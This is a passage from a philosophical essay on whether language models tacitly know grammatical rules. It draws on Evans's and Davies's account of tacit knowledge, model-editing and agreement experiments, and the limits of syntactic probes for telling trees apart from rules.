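Devitt also doubts that people need to represent the structure of each sentence they use. He suggests that thoughts may be structured much like the sentences that express them, so a speaker could turn one into the other without representing the syntax of either. Similarly, a network's activations might have the structure of a tree without representing that tree, unless the rest of the network uses them as Shea and Ramsey would require.

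### One mechanism or a hundred

If a system doesn't store a rule, what does it mean to say that it embodies that rule and not another with the same results? Gareth Evans gave an influential answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives the meaning of each name and predicate, plus a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences.

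The two theories differ in what they suggest about the speaker. Suppose an injury makes the speaker forget a name. If the speaker has a single ability for each name, all ten sentences containing that name should become unintelligible together. If the speaker has a separate ability for each of the 100 sentences, there is no reason to expect this pattern. Evans held that a speaker tacitly knows the second theory only if the speaker's abilities have common causes where the theory has common parts.

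Martin Davies developed this idea into a set of conditions, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies them to language models. Tacit knowledge in this sense requires more than outputs that fit a rule, but the system need not store the rule explicitly. Its inputs and outputs must have meanings, and a common mechanism must handle all the cases that fall under the rule. The inputs in those cases must also share some property that triggers the mechanism. Davies thought that networks with distributed activations would fail this last condition, because a word like "coffee" produces a different pattern in each context. Budding relaxes the condition to require only that similar inputs have nearby vectors.

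Budding's evidence is about factual knowledge rather than grammar. Meng and colleagues found that editing one layer of GPT-J could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to differently worded questions about the tower's location and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if a common mechanism handled all those questions. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which makes it less clear where any such mechanism is.

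The same reasoning applies to grammar. A network could have a separate association for each noun-verb pair, or one mechanism that passes grammatical number from any subject to its verb. If there is one mechanism, damaging it should impair agreement for all the pairs. The attention heads that carry information from fillers to verbs in Kumon and Yanaka's experiments look like a shared mechanism of this kind.

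How a network generalises from its training can also indicate what it has learned. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained transformers on English-like text in which every verb was right next to its subject. The models had never seen a sentence like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", yet they preferred it to the version with "are". A model relying on memorised pairs of neighbouring words would have preferred "cabinets are". So the models had learned something more general than their training examples, although it need not have involved building a tree.

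Ordinary judgements of grammaticality are weaker evidence. Johnsen's *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) tests whether models reproduce contrasts that linguists take as evidence of a hierarchical grammar, including auxiliary placement in questions. If a model's judgements match people's, the model conforms to the grammar in those cases. Finding out whether one mechanism is responsible for the match requires interventions or tests on sentences very unlike the training data.

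Budding adds that a rule for subject–verb agreement could be tacit in one sense, because researchers need special tools to find it, and explicit in another, because they could in principle describe it once they found it. Calling it explicit for that reason seems misleading, since an engineer can describe an adding machine's rule for carrying by looking at its gears, even though the machine only embodies the rule.

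### Trees and rules

Whether a network represents a sentence's tree and whether it represents the rules of grammar are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Builds a tree for each sentence | Builds no tree |
|---|---|---|
| Stores rules and consults them | A parser that reads a grammar from a file | A program that looks up "use 'are' after a plural subject" and remembers only the subject's number |
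| Only embodies rules | A circuit wired to produce trees | A network with a marker for "plural subject, verb still to come" |

A syntactic probe can only provide evidence about the difference between the columns. It learns to predict something that varies from sentence to sentence, such as the number of links between two words. The rule that verbs agree with their subjects is the same in every English sentence, so a researcher has no contrasting labels to train a probe on. If a network has the rule, the rule is in its weights, which stay the same while the activations change. In a multilingual model, a probe could detect whether a text is in English or Japanese, and therefore which rules apply, but this wouldn't show that the model contains a statement of those rules.

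One also can't infer the rules from the trees. Even if interventions established that a network represents the correct tree for every sentence it reads, the network might build those trees by applying a linguist's rules or by combining thousands of narrower regularities about particular words. Experiments like Evans's imagined injury could help distinguish these possibilities, because damage to a general rule should affect many words at once. But they wouldn't show whether the network builds trees, because a mechanism that serves every verb may depend only on whether the subject is plural.
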